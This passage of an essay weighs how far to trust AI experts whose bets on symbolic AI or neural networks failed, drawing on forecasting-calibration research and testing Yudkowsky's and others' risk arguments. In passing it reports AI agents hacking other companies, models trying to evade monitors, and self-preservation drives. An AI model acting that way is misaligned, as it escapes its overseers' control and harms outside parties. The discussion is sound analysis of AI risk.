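His result depends on the 10% he started with. Someone who started at 1% for the same claims would rise to 14.2%, a roughly fourteenfold increase. So the weight given to a worried expert makes the most difference to listeners who would otherwise think the danger remote. Many politicians and members of the public are in that position, which favours Shah's side. Shah also objected that a project's value depends on much more than the chance that its supporters are right. He later noted that if a funder divides resources in proportion to the weight given to each person's outlook, cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources.

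### Which losses say more

A loss can reveal much more about an expert's judgment if he stated how confident he was. An expert is well calibrated if his stated confidence matches how often he is right, so when he says 99%, he should be wrong once in a hundred times. An overconfident expert who says 99% but is wrong 40% of the time is forty times as likely to fail on any one claim. If a listener had thought an expert equally likely to be either kind, one such failure should make her about 98% sure that he is overconfident. If he had said 60%, a single loss would be hardly any evidence against him, because he would have expected to be wrong 40% of the time.

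Few experts state a probability when they back an approach to AI, so a listener usually has to judge their confidence from their tone. Ngo pointed out that this is risky. One speaker may give his own view before taking account of what others think, while another may have already adjusted his view towards the consensus. The first will sound more overconfident even if his judgment is just as good.

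The date matters because the evidence changed. In 1975 a good judge could easily have bet against many-layered networks, since nobody had shown how to train them well. By 2015 these networks had won the ImageNet contest and kept improving. If only 10% of good judges and 40% of ordinary ones were still betting against them by then (these figures are also invented), an expert who made that bet in 2015 would have a 20% chance of being a good judge, compared with 43% in the original example. How long ago the expert was wrong also matters. Garfinkel admits that it may be unfair to hold an essay a man wrote at twenty against him in his forties, though he thinks people's style of thinking changes less than its quality.

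The expert's reasons show what kind of mistake he made. Suppose two researchers said in 1990 that neural networks would achieve nothing important by 2010. One said that they needed thousands of times more computing power than was likely to be available by then. The other said that no network could ever learn to recognise objects. Both were roughly right about the date, but the first had identified the real obstacle, and when fast graphics chips arrived she could have changed her mind about neural networks while keeping her theory. If both had said 2020 instead, both would have been wrong, but there would still be good reason to trust the first more. Denrell thinks that people who expected the Beatles to fail were probably sensible on the evidence they had, and a researcher who was wrong for a good reason deserves the same leniency.

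How much one failed prediction lowers a listener's opinion of an expert should depend on the rest of the expert's record, even if the prediction was confident, late and badly argued. Someone compiling that record fairly would choose forecasts by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every checkable forecast in the expert's books and interviews between two dates. They would score the little-noticed successes along with the famous failures, and do the same for the expert's rivals. Without such a record, a listener who knows of only one failed prediction has to allow for successes that nobody mentioned.

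## Does good judgment on one question carry over to another

A full and fairly chosen track record would show how well an expert has judged past questions about AI. It helps a listener decide how much to trust the expert on AI risk only to the extent that good judgment carries over from those questions to AI risk, as premise 3 assumes. Nobody can measure this carry-over directly, but researchers have studied carry-over in other fields for decades and have collected some evidence about AI since 2022.

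Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Their disagreement made it hard to say what an expert was. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. On average, the forecasters did little better than guessing at random, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Degrees and years of experience made little difference. People who explained most events with one big idea did worse than people who drew on many, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

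This seems to count against anyone who spent a career on one paradigm, including those whose paradigm won. Hinton's statement that deep learning will be able to do everything relies on one big idea as much as Newell and Simon's claim about symbols does.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how they recruited volunteers online, picked out the 2% who consistently did best, and put them in teams. These "superforecasters" beat even the intelligence agencies' analysts. They kept doing well on new questions, so good judgment did carry over from one question about world events to another. Tetlock credited their habits of mind more than their knowledge, particularly their readiness to revise their views when the facts changed.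 But the questions were about geopolitics and economics and had answers within a few years at most, so the tournament didn't test whether this skill extends to AI risk.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, is the best-tested method for weighting experts by their records. Agencies use it when they need a number they can't get from data, such as how many people a given dose of a biological weapon would harm. Cooke (2016) sets out the procedure in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

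The analyst asks each expert two kinds of question. The target questions are the ones the agency wants answered. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer.

Those numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst works out what share of the true answers fell in each interval. If the shares are s₁ to s₄ and the stated probabilities are p₁ to p₄, then over N questions the mismatch is

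2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. (The analyst reads it off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A score near 1 means that the answers fit her probabilities well, and a score near 0 means that they almost certainly don't. For ten calibration questions, the formula gives these results:

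| Answers below her range | In the lower half | In the upper half | Above her range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could do well on this score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model adds an information score. The analyst takes an interval slightly wider than everything the experts proposed and measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread across it. An expert who puts 90% of her probability in the central half of the interval scores about 0.37, while putting the same 90% in the central tenth raises her score to about 1.76.

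An expert's weight is the product of her accuracy and information scores, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, score best on the calibration questions. These rules discourage experts from feigning certainty. An expert who narrows her ranges from half the interval to a tenth makes her information score nearly five times as large. But if she then misses six answers in ten instead of two, her accuracy score falls by a factor of more than 400. Cooke adds that giving an expert zero weight doesn't mean rejecting her, since a few of her colleagues may already have provided the same information.

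### What 33 studies found

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. The topics included invasive carp in Lake Erie, volcanoes in Italy, melting ice sheets and mistakes by flight crews. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions.

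Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, even though they were answering questions in their own field. Being an expert on volcanoes evidently doesn't make someone good at saying how sure she is about them.

Weighting the experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. That was a lenient test, because Colson and Cooke scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. In a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 0.001.

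The advantage was much smaller on the harder test, though. Colson and Cooke score forecasts by multiplying statistical accuracy by informativeness. Performance-weighted forecasts typically scored 3.4 times as high as equally weighted ones on the lenient test, but only 1.4 times as high on the harder one. This drop, which they call an out-of-sample penalty, came entirely from lower accuracy. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored about three quarters as high for statistical accuracy as the equally weighted ones, but were about twice as informative.

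So selecting the experts with good records made the forecasts narrower but somewhat less well calibrated. An engineer who has to choose the thickness of a pipe may gladly accept that. It looks less attractive for AI risk, where a listener has more to fear from false confidence than from a wide range.

Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model would do on new questions, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one.

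Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against his model. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, and together they give tails 50%. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the reweighted forecast gives tails only 32%, and the analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. The method always shifts weight towards the expert who did worse on the removed question. Cooke has a stake in the model, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and he is right about the bias. Even on his preferred test, however, performance weights did worse than equal ones for some panels. In a study of surgical procedures, they did worse however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them.

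It also takes many questions to weight experts reliably. Colson and Cooke found that the weights didn't consistently pick out the more accurate experts until they were based on more than 70% of the calibration questions. With fewer, an expert's weight varied a lot depending on which questions were included. Removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

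In these studies, good judgment on some questions did carry over to others, but the questions were similar, covered one subject, and were usually answered in one sitting. Colson and Cooke had to test calibration questions against other calibration questions, because the true answers to the target questions rarely become known.

### A paradigm bet as a calibration question

A researcher's bet on symbolic AI or neural networks is only one question, which is little evidence of how well calibrated they are. If a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges miss the truth 10% of the time and an overconfident expert's miss half the time, a single miss is five times as probable from the overconfident expert. Six misses in ten are about 1,500 times as probable. The bet on an approach to AI is weaker evidence than even a single miss, because the researcher seldom gave a range or a probability.

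The AI experts also chose which questions to answer. In Cooke's method, every panelist answers the same questions. In AI, one researcher made a sweeping prediction, another made a cautious one and a third made none, so a listener can't compare them on a common scale.

The question of which kind of AI would work also came from a neighbouring subject, since it is about capability rather than goals and control. It is more closely related to the danger than seismometer sales are to eruptions, but an agency worried about an eruption would not weight volcanologists by whether they had predicted which seismometer design would sell best. Calibration questions about goals and control would ask, for example, how often a new model will try to evade its monitors in a test, how many months a company will take to disclose an accident, or whether a government will use a new power to block a release.

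No expert has a long scored record on questions like these. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that researchers who forecast human-level AI have too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

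The paradigm bet is in one respect better evidence about an expert's judgment on AI risk than anything in Cooke's studies, because the two questions are more alike. Both are large questions that take decades to settle, and people have to answer them while the evidence is thin. The ability to estimate nitrogen levels in Chesapeake Bay may have little to do with the ability to see where a whole field is going. But the bet is still only one observation of an expert's judgment.

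### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, led by Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. Some questions were about the next few years and others were about catastrophes by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

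Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to results that did occur.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
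| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had the best measured records in the tournament, but those records came mostly from world events, and on AI they did worse than the specialists. A listener who discounts symbolic researchers for misjudging neural networks should be willing to discount superforecasters on AI for the same reason. Doing so would mainly weaken the case that the risk is low. In a smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions that might narrow their disagreement. The worried group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

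The experts' forecasts of AI progress were closer than the superforecasters', but the climate questions are a reason for caution about assuming the same for AI risk. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and here the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

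Specialists may expect more from the technology they study, which would have helped them on AI, where progress was fast, and hurt them on climate, where it was slow. In that case, the AI experts' better results would reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the period. Better language models were also behind all four AI results, so they don't count as four separate successes.

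The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

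Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a difference more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Listening to more experts might therefore help more than deciding which ones to discount.

### What a correlation near zero leaves open

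The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a listener has no reason to lean toward the worried or the unworried side on the grounds that better forecasters favor it.

This result doesn't show that good judgment fails to carry over to long-run risk. To test that, the institute would need to score each participant's short-run and long-run forecasts. It has scored the short-run ones, but it can't score the others until much later in the century. The participants who were accurate in the short run could turn out to be much closer to the truth about AI risk than the others, or no closer. A correlation near zero could even arise if the best forecasters clustered around a sensible middle figure while the worst scattered on both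 sides of it.

The result counts a little against strong carry-over. If skill at short-run questions helped greatly with long-run ones, and the evidence in 2022 pointed clearly to a high or a low risk, the skilled participants should have moved in that direction together. They didn't, so at least one of those assumptions is probably false.

But the tournament could easily have missed a moderate relationship, because nearly everyone in it was good at forecasting. Similarly, height matters a lot in basketball, but much less among professional players, who are almost all tall. If, for example, skill and worry had a correlation of 0.5 among people in general, and participants varied only 30% as much in skill, the correlation among participants would be about 0.17. In a sample of 169, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would have had trouble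 telling such a relationship from noise.

The mix of topics makes this worse. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, so someone who understood AI very well but knew nothing about hydrogen could have had a mediocre score. Many questions were also about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which the institute says is partly why the two simple rules did so well. A participant could therefore score well by habitually expecting little to change, but that wouldn't help them judge whether an unprecedented event will occur.

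More questions will resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree sharply on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The answers can show which group understood the pace of AI better, but they can test views about risk only where worried and unworried people expected different things to happen by 2030.

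### Forecasts about AI since 2025

A later survey, which covered only AI, asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to forecast what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most participants followed the newsletter AI Digest, and many were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

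Participants who expected these machines by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. Average scores were −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). As in the tournament, neither camp was clearly better at forecasting, so a person's view on one of the most disputed questions in AI was almost no help in predicting how well they would forecast the next year. The survey is a weaker test of whether worry is related to accuracy, though, because so few participants were unworried.

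It also shows that accuracy can carry over poorly between questions about the same technology. The median forecasts were very close for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%), and for a test of machine-learning research (1.1, against 1.13). But the same participants expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

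Participants also judged their own uncertainty less well on revenue than on the machine-learning test. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the machine-learning test, 87% of these ranges contained it, so those participants were slightly too cautious, but on revenue only 58% did. These results all come from one year and one questionnaire. Good benchmark forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion, which, like keeping control of AI, depend on what people do with it.

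The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about AI every month. So far the forecasts have mostly been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025, in which the median expert thought that the best system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (It did so by solving five problems out of fifteen, so luck could have moved the score a good deal.)

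In the April and May 2026 round, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

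The superforecasters had noticed that they were behind. Panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters started lower and had more room to rise, but their larger move also fits Tetlock's account of what makes them good. Their willingness to revise a forecast may be the part of their skill that carries over best to AI, even if their first forecast is poor. By that standard, a researcher who bet against neural networks and changed her mind in 2013 has shown a useful quality that someone who was right from the start never had to show.

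People who expected rapid progress have the better recent record of forecasting AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Many of them had bet on scaling, so their good judgment about the approach seems to have carried over to their later forecasts of capability. But they may simply be optimistic out of habit because they have a product to sell, and 18 months of fast progress can't rule this out, since optimistic forecasts would look accurate in such a period either way.

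None of this extends to risk yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel repeatedly underestimated capability, and that is a reason to think these figures are too low as well if the experts reasoned that AI would be too weak to cause a catastrophe. If they reasoned that people would keep control of strong systems, their mistakes about benchmarks matter much less. The institute wants to learn what its most accurate panelists believe about other topics, which would at least repeat the tournament's comparison with more questions about AI.

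AI systems that forecast have the same problem as people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. The institute already publishes AI forecasts of catastrophic risk. An AI system can build a far longer record than any person by answering thousands of short-run questions, but it has no more resolved questions about catastrophes to learn from than Hinton or LeCun do.

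### Knowing the subject and worrying about it

If judgment carries over only weakly, a listener might look instead at whether an expert knows about AI risk itself. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

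Many respondents knew little about safety research. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The respondents least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

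Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, a listener should discount unworried experts who haven't read it, whichever approach to AI they backed. But unworried experts would also be less familiar with the research if concern is what leads people to read it. A researcher who is already frightened has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than a colleague who finds the whole idea silly.

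The correlations don't strongly favour Field's reading. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. A few safety researchers could account for most of this correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, were more familiar with the ideas, and disagreed with the belief much more strongly than the others did. Field's averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and holding the belief. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the idea, an assumed figure, then the safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between knowing the idea and holding the belief, even if knowledge made no difference to anybody else. People often become safety researchers because they are already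 worried.

In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI. He asked about their beliefs before and after. Concern rose slightly, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. This is weak evidence against the view that knowledge changes minds, because only 87 people finished the reading, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading may have less effect than years of study.

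Measuring knowledge by vocabulary has another problem. Although 63% of the respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Some respondents had evidently met the idea without the name or worked it out for themselves. An expert who doesn't know the term may still understand the argument, and may have rejected it for good reasons.

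Sarma and colleagues give a reason to doubt that knowledge alone could settle the matter. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, and unfamiliarity with the research can hardly explain that. Both of Field's explanations are probably true of some respondents, but his survey can't show how many fit each one, particularly as only about 10% of the people he emailed replied and those interested in safety were more likely to answer. Researchers could learn more by randomly offering machine learning students a full course on AI risk and asking for their views again a year later.

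A listener can check an individual expert without waiting for that study. She can see whether he states the argument about self-preservation accurately before he rejects it, or just dismisses it as science fiction. If he has never come across the argument, his opinion that there is nothing in it deserves less weight. She should test worried experts too, since Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. If a worried expert can't explain how developers train a model, his predictions about what training will produce deserve less weight.

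## When a claim about risk rests on the lost paradigm

Even if good judgment doesn't carry over at all, premise 3 can still hold when the expert's claim about risk depends on the approach that failed. A listener can assess that dependence by looking only at the expert's argument.

To measure it, let C be the expert's claim about a paradigm and S the claim that AI will be safe. An expert who isn't certain of C should have

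P(S) = P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)

When events refute C, the expert's confidence in S should change to P(S | not C). The size of the change is the dependence.

Suppose that in 1995 two experts were both 90% sure that neural networks would never be able to plan. The first thought AI was harmless mainly for that reason. She put the chance of safety at 99% if networks could never plan and at 60% if they could. The second trusted governments and companies to stop any dangerous machine, so he put the chances at 96% and 94%. Their overall estimates in 1995 would have been almost the same, 95.1% for her and 95.8% for him. Now that networks can plan, her estimate should fall to 60% and his only to 94%, so the mistake they shared seriously weakens only her reassurance about AI risk.

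Experts hardly ever publish figures like these, so a listener has to estimate from the argument itself how much it depends on the lost paradigm. She can list its premises and, wherever one assumes a hand-written program, substitute a network that learned from data. Then she checks whether each premise is still true and whether the conclusion still follows. For example, the reassurance that a program only does what its programmers told it to do fails for a language model, because nobody told it how to answer each question. The premise that a machine with access to bank accounts can do more damage than one without is still true, because it doesn't depend on whether people wrote the machine's program or trained it.

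This substitution test is easy to abuse, because an advocate can replace every failed premise with a new one and claim that the argument still holds. A new premise should count only if there is evidence for it.

### A warning from 2008

Yudkowsky's early writing is a good test case because he worried about AI long before neural networks succeeded and expected little of them. Garfinkel cited some of Yudkowsky's old predictions to argue that people should defer to him less. The substitution test instead checks which parts of his warning depended on AI being a hand-written program, regardless of how reliable he is.

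In 2008 he wrote that symbolic AI systems would never reach general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. But he was scornful of neural networks too. He complained that their supporters treated every failure of logic-based AI as a point in their favour, as if there were only two ways to build an AI. Neural networks had also failed to produce one for thirty years, he pointed out, though he granted that this proved nothing by itself. He also mocked the hope that a network would become intelligent because it resembled the brain.

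His other complaint was about safety. A user can't tell how a neural network reaches its decisions, and the method's developers hadn't been thinking about the long-term dangers. He feared the world would end up with powerful methods that nobody could make safe without redoing decades of work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how superhuman AI would arrive, at length in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with the right insight and fairly little computing power writing a program that could read and improve its own source code. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so it might leave humanity far behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many groups to contribute pieces and trade them, so that no single machine would get far ahead of the rest.

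| Premise in 2008 | With a trained network instead |
|---|---|
| A small team can do it with little computing power | Fails |
| The program improves itself by rewriting its code | Needs rewording |
| It passes humanity within weeks or hours | Wrong so far, open for the future |
| Capability does not bring good goals | Survives |
| Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off | Survives, if the machine pursues goals persistently |
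| Nobody can see how a neural network reaches its decisions | Was already about networks, and matters more now |

Companies that spend billions on computing have taken the place of the small team, and several of them have models of similar strength, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

The premise about rewriting code fails in the form Yudkowsky first gave it. A hand-written program's abilities are in its source code, so a program that is good at programming could read that code and improve it. But a language model's abilities are in billions of learned numbers, and the model can't look through them and see which to change. Somebody has to train a better model, which takes data, experiments and months of computing. AI systems now help with that work, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available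 models for the evaluation group METR and found fast progress in the abilities that AI research requires. This is evidence for a reworded premise, that AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Improvement of this kind is slower than the kind Yudkowsky first pictured, because each round has to wait for a training run.

The sudden jump mattered to the argument about danger as well as timing. If a machine goes from harmless to unstoppable in an afternoon, its makers get one attempt at giving it good goals, whereas a rise over years lets them find out what goes wrong in weaker machines. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. These incidents support Yudkowsky's view that capable machines will do things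 their makers did not intend, but they also count against the 2008 picture, in which nobody would have had such a warning. He could answer that the first machine strong enough to take over still allows only one attempt, however gradually its predecessors arrived. That is true, but the attempt is less risky if lessons from the predecessors apply to it, and whether they do is now a large part of the dispute.

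The modern version of the warning has mostly dropped the premises that failed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. None of these points requires a hand-written program. The statement keeps a milder form of the jump, predicting that AI with human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence. One of its examples is Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year.

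Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, had already answered that example in 2023, when Yudkowsky used it in an interview. Go has a simple rule for who won, so a program can play against itself and score every game without human help. Most scientific research has no similar rule. Pope expected single skills to improve suddenly but overall ability to rise smoothly. Progress since then fits this fairly well. It has been especially fast in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can mark the answer automatically.

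### Was the mistake only about timing?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who took scaling seriously early on, thinks Yudkowsky's main mistake about neural networks was about timing. In his view, Yudkowsky never denied that networks could work, but thought they would be much harder to make safe than systems designed to be mathematically tractable. Gwern thinks Yudkowsky was right about that, since researchers still can't fully explain what goes on inside them. He adds that almost everyone misjudged the timing, because in 2008 the best laboratories had achieved little more than recognising handwritten digits. He makes a partial exception for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who got the date about right but expected discoveries about the brain to matter far more than they did.

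Yudkowsky seems to have misjudged the paradigm as well as the timing, expecting some method other than neural networks to produce advanced AI first. One defender argues that his jokes about the brain made only the logical point that resembling it in one respect doesn't guarantee intelligence. That point is correct, but it is hard to read the essays and conclude that he expected networks to succeed. He has since acknowledged that he misjudged them, and even a critical reviewer of his later book credits him for admitting it. By 2023 he was guessing that smarter-than-human AI might need no more than two further breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

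The dispute between Gwern and the critics has little bearing on whether the claim about risk rests on the lost paradigm. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain that neural networks would fail, that would not weaken the premise that making an AI more capable doesn't give it good goals.

Pope thinks the old remarks show that Yudkowsky expected deep learning to be harder than it turned out to be, and that he therefore probably also overestimates how hard it is to make AI safe. Pope also points out that Yudkowsky once assumed a well-known method for generating images could not have worked on the first try, but its inventor says it did, in less than a day. Two examples are not much evidence that misjudging how hard AI is to build carries over to judging how hard it is to make safe.

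Pope's point about rockets bears more directly on dependence. Yudkowsky had said that he must be wrong about something, but that engineers' mistakes in building their first rocket don't make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky is the onlooker who says the rocket will fail, not the engineer, and that if the onlooker is wrong about rockets, the chance of a successful flight should go up.

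Pope is right that correcting most of Yudkowsky's mistakes should make catastrophe seem less likely. For example, if a sudden jump would make catastrophe more likely, evidence against a sudden jump should lower our estimate of the risk. But correcting one of the mistakes should raise it. Yudkowsky thought neural networks were among the worst methods for safety, so by his own reasoning, their success made catastrophe more likely. A listener therefore has to work out whether giving up each refuted premise raises or lowers the estimate, not just count the premises.

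Pope also disputes a premise about goals that survives the substitution only if evolution is a good analogy for training. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and like ice cream, so training a model for one goal may give it others. Pope answers that evolution shaped only the genome, which sets up how a person learns, so it had no way to correct someone who was acquiring a taste for ice cream. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, whereas human values appear constantly in the writing a model is trained on. Developers adjust the network itself, so they can decline to reward what they don't want. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because the reward often comes from another trained system, and nobody knows exactly what that system favors.

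This seems to justify dropping the evolution analogy from the argument, or at least giving it little weight. The premise still has support from trained systems, such as the agent that ran to the coin's old position. Pope's case may also fit later models less well than today's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says that if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical person would want. But he is still very worried about future systems.

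### Reassurances under the same test

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell collected the reassurances he kept hearing from colleagues. Several were claims about capability. A panel of AI researchers reported that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

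The Mars comparison is reassuring only if dangerous AI is far away, so recent progress has removed most of that reassurance. The same is true of any comfort people took from Marcus's 2022 article about deep learning hitting a wall. But losing this reassurance doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Russell's list also includes the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. He thinks it hardly deserves an answer, and it is a poor guide to machines with much broader abilities, but it does show that a machine can be better than people at something without being a threat.

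Being wrong about what AI could do mostly doesn't undermine an expert's claim that people will control what they build. The psychologist Steven Pinker told readers not to worry because advanced societies have a "culture of safety". That claim doesn't depend on whether AI uses symbols or neural networks, so a listener should check it against how companies and governments behave. Russell rightly answers it on those terms. He points to Chernobyl and Fukushima, and says that a culture of safety depends on people who point out what might go wrong, which is what Pinker wants them to stop doing.

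An expert who backed the winning approach to AI can still give a reassurance that assumes the older one. LeCun helped invent deep learning, yet he told people that AI systems will not have destructive drives such as self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them." That claim fits a hand-written program better than a trained network. Programmers decide what to put into a hand-written program, but when they train a network, they choose the data and the rewards and find out afterwards what it has learned. LeCun could reply that people should build a different kind of AI whose goals designers do set directly. That may be a good plan, but it gives no reassurance about the systems companies are building now.

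### Russell's fixed objective

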